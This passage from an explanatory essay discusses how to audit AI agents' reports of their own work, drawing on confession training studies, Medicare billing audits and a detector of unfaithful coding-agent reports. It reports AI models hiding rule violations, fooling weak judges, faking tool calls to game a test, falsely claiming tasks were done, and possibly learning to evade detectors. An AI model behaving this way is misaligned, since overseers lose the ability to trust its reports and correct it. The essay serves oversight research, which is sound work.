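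In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words. It labeled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without getting the counts right, then admitted the failure in its confession. Across OpenAI's stress tests, the rate of false negatives, in which the model broke a rule and then hid it, was 4.4%. As training went on, the model got better at fooling a weak judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate.

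That last result also shows the method's main limitation, which is that confessions can reveal misconduct but don't reduce the model's incentive to misbehave. A supervisor would still see a false DONE code beside an honest confession, so the dashboard would have to display both. The Decoder reports that confessions usually failed because the instructions were unclear, so a vague rule for DONE would probably make them less reliable too.

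The 4.4% doesn't include false confessions, which waste reviewers' time. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had no confession training, confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about four traits it had never been trained to have. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Feng and colleagues found that directly rewarding admissions can strengthen those a model still makes occasionally, but can't revive them once they have disappeared from its sampled answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory harm performance. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that honesty may still be the best policy when a grader's errors are random, but that an agent able to predict the errors may have reason to exploit them.

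### Choosing which tickets to audit

An audit needs some tickets chosen at random and can add others that look suspicious. With time for 600 tickets, a supervisor might draw 400 at random from all 16,000 and pick another 200 that closed unusually fast or whose logs contain no test run. The supervisor will probably find more faults per hour in the targeted tickets, but can use only the random ones to estimate how common faults are, since the others were chosen for looking suspicious.

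Random audits also encourage honest reporting. Zhang and colleagues asked models to rate how much each part of a prompt had influenced their answer, then checked some ratings by changing the rated part and seeing whether the answer changed. Each check used only a few trials, so even a truthful rating could lose points by chance. If the auditor checked mainly the parts a model had rated as important, the model could avoid losing points by rating everything as unimportant. The researchers prove that choosing a small share of the checks without regard to the ratings makes truthful reporting better than rating everything as unimportant.

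The same thing could happen with CHECK_DISABLED. If supervisors review only the tickets on which the agent admits disabling a check, and a review sometimes lowers the agent's score, training will favour agents that don't admit it.

User complaints are a poor substitute for random selection. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents about different kinds of failure. The failures the users considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

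### Re-coding blind

The US government's audits of hospital bills in the 1980s are a good model for the next step. The *National DRG Validation Study Update*, from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes how auditors checked Medicare bills from 1988. They took every bill whose insurance number ended in 95, removed those outside the study's scope, and selected every 33rd remaining bill from a random starting point. This gave 2,680 bills from 1,744 hospitals.

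Specialists from the American Medical Records Association, which was independent of the hospitals, re-coded the charts blind. When their DRG differed from the hospital's, a second coding expert reviewed the chart and a physician then identified the correct diagnoses. A third coding expert compared all the results, and the inspector general's medical officer settled any remaining disputes.

This procedure gives hospitals several chances to have a correct code recognised. But nobody rechecked the charts on which the first re-coder agreed with the hospital, so further review could lower the measured error rate but not raise it. An auditor of the ticket agent could correct for this by also sending a few of the matching tickets for a second review.

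Hospitals couldn't supply 229 of the charts, mostly because the records were missing or destroyed. Auditors found errors in 361 of the other 2,451. If every missing chart had also contained an error, the rate would have been 22.0% instead of 14.7%. The auditors found that the remaining sample still represented Medicare patients well, so the true figure is probably much closer to 14.7%. An audit of agent tickets should likewise list those with no log separately, since leaving them out would reward whatever caused the logs to disappear.

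Software can compare an agent's codes with its log before a person reads anything. In *AgentSWE*, agents that had built new software made six unsupported reports, and in four of them they vouched for code that had never run in its final form. Software could catch this mismatch by comparing timestamps.

The agent must not be able to write to the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

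An audit can also be too narrow to find the errors that matter. Medicare's 2004 rules didn't require test results, so a private insurer could pass an audit even if the patient didn't have the diagnosed condition. An audit that accepts the ticket agent's own statement that the tests passed has the same weakness.

### Which way the errors run

An error rate alone doesn't show whether a reporter is careless or biased, so the federal auditors also counted how many errors raised the hospital's payment and how many lowered it. Hsia, Krushat and Fagan (1988) published the first national results, based on bills from October 1984 to March 1985.

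| | 1985 audit | 1988 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Charts re-coded | 7,050 | 2,451 |
| Bills with an error that changed the DRG | 20.8% | 14.7% |
| Share of those errors that favoured the hospital | 61.7% | 50.7% |
| Net effect on Medicare's payments | $308 million too much | $69.8 million too little |

Careless coders should make mistakes in both directions, and earlier studies had found an even split. If each error had an even chance of favouring the hospital, the share favouring hospitals in the 1985 sample would usually fall within about three points of 50%. The actual share was 61.7%, far outside that range. The 1988 result is well within about five points of 50%, the range expected for that sample, and the $69.8 million is also small enough to be due to chance.

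In 1985, about 128 errors per 1,000 bills favoured the hospital and 80 went against it. In 1988 the figures were about 75 and 72. Nearly all of the improvement came from a drop in errors that favoured the hospital. If hospitals had just become more careful, both kinds of error should have fallen by a similar proportion.

An auditor who looked only at the even total for 1988 would have missed two opposite patterns. Physicians caused 227 of the errors by writing down the wrong diagnosis, and only 43.2% of these favoured the hospital. Hospitals caused another 96 by replacing the correct principal diagnosis with a secondary one, and 66.7% of these favoured the hospital. The HHS Office of Inspector General suggests that having to sign a statement had made physicians careful, while the threat of outside review had not fully stopped hospitals from reordering diagnoses. The agency that ran Medicare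 credited experience, review and training for the overall improvement.

The inspector general concluded that DRG creep had been eliminated, but Carter, Newhouse and Relles still found creep in 1988. Both can be right, because the audit counted codes that the chart didn't support, and much of the creep may have come from fuller coding of what was in the chart.

Careless errors can split unevenly between those that favour the agent and those that don't. Suppose the ticket agent has finished 12,000 tickets and left 4,000 unfinished, and it picks the wrong category at random 5% of the time. It would wrongly withhold DONE from 600 finished tickets and wrongly give it to 200 unfinished ones. Only a quarter of its errors would be in its favour, so an even split would be a sign of bias. The auditor should instead compare the error rates for finished and unfinished tickets, which are both 5% here.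 It is more reasonable to expect an even split with hundreds of DRGs, most of which have both better-paid and worse-paid alternatives.

Errors that run mostly in one direction also don't prove intent. In *AgentSWE*, every report that the record contradicted had claimed completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Habit could produce that pattern as easily as gaming. A supervisor can infer from the direction of the errors that something is biasing the codes, and the experiment with two instructions may then help to identify it.

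### Detecting false claims automatically

People can re-code only a few hundred tickets a quarter, but software could check every ticket. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from developers' real conversations with coding agents against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

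The researchers had first studied 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user objected. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place. A check that looked only for passing tests would have accepted the report. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out a disputed claim.

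The researchers then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each claim in a report and compare it with the earlier record, guided by the kinds of error they had found. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false or unsupported claims it flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
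| Share of its flags that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |

The test covered 2,356 claims. The published rates imply that about 484 of them were false or unsupported, and that FaithDetector caught 421, missed 63 and wrongly flagged 42 others. One claim it caught described a list as having "infinite scroll" when users had to press a "Load more" button. In one false alarm, the detector rejected a claim about a file that an installation command normally creates, because nobody had confirmed that the file existed.

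False alarms would matter more if false claims were rarer. If only 100 of 10,000 claims were false, the detector would catch about 87 of them and wrongly flag about 220 of the others, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. The results may somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, since Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations could share its errors. All the conversations came from public software projects.

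If the detector caught 87% of the ticket agent's false DONE codes, it would deter them even without an extra penalty, which requires a catch rate above 80%. But that margin is small, and the 87% rate comes from agents that had never trained against the detector. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. With a penalty of 1, false codes would be deterred as long as the catch rate stayed above 40%, though honest agents would lose more from each false alarm.

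An agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims can satisfy the detector by claiming very little. Yang and colleagues suggest testing any scoring scheme on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges too much. All three should score the same for the work, and the accurate report should score highest for reporting. Developers can add codes to the same test, so that an agent that finished a ticket and reported CANNOT_JUDGE would score lower than one that reported DONE.
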